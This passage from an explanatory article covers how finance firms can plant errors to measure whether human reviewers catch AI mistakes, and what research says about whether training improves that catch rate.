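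Loan applications and insurance claims need more care because real people are waiting for answers. A lender should test with closed cases, with the names changed, and never add a false debt to a live application. In bookkeeping, the department should remove the planted entries before they reach the ledger, and confirm before the close that all 50 are gone. It should also keep them out of any data the AI learns from.

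The test creates an opportunity for fraud, too. An employee whose false invoice is discovered could claim it was a planted error. To prevent this, internal audit can keep a sealed list of the planted errors, with at least two people approving each addition, and compare it with what the reviewers found. Reviewers should see the result soon after each decision, so that they can learn from it and don't call a supplier about a planted invoice.

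### Whether training raises the catch rate

No published controlled study from 2025 or 2026 appears to show that reviewers in accounting, audit or finance catch more AI errors after training, or when they judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. Trials of AI in accounting mainly compare people with and without access to AI. The most relevant experiments on judging a case before seeing the AI's answer took place outside finance, with meal choices and veterinary scans.

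An older experiment gives some reason for optimism. In *Training Auditors to Perform Analytical Procedures Using Metacognitive Skills* (2015), Plumlee, Rixom and Rosman taught auditors to think of several explanations for an unusual figure and then eliminate those that didn't fit the facts. Auditors who learned both steps came up with more and better explanations. The analyst with the energy bill could have used that training. But the experiment didn't involve AI, and the auditors already knew the figure was unusual, so it didn't test whether they would notice a problem themselves.

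Evidence from cybersecurity training is discouraging. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system over eight months. Employees who received training had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than those who didn't. Phishing is a reasonable comparison because spotting it, like checking AI outputs, means catching rare, plausible-looking problems during a busy day. But checking is a payment reviewer's job, which it wasn't for most of those employees, so a good course for reviewers might do better.

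A firm can test whether its own training course works by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and planting the same errors in the work both halves check. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 70% to 80%, the firm would need about 290 planted errors in each group, and more if a few reviewers account for most of the results. A large bank could manage that in a year, but smaller firms would have to pool their tests, perhaps through a professional body.

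Until someone does this, firms should probably spend money first on changes whose effects they can observe directly, such as giving each reviewer fewer cases and showing the source document on the same screen as the proposal. Training is still worthwhile, because reviewers need to understand what a deposit is to spot a misclassified one. But course completion is evidence only of attendance, so boards should also ask for the catch rate.
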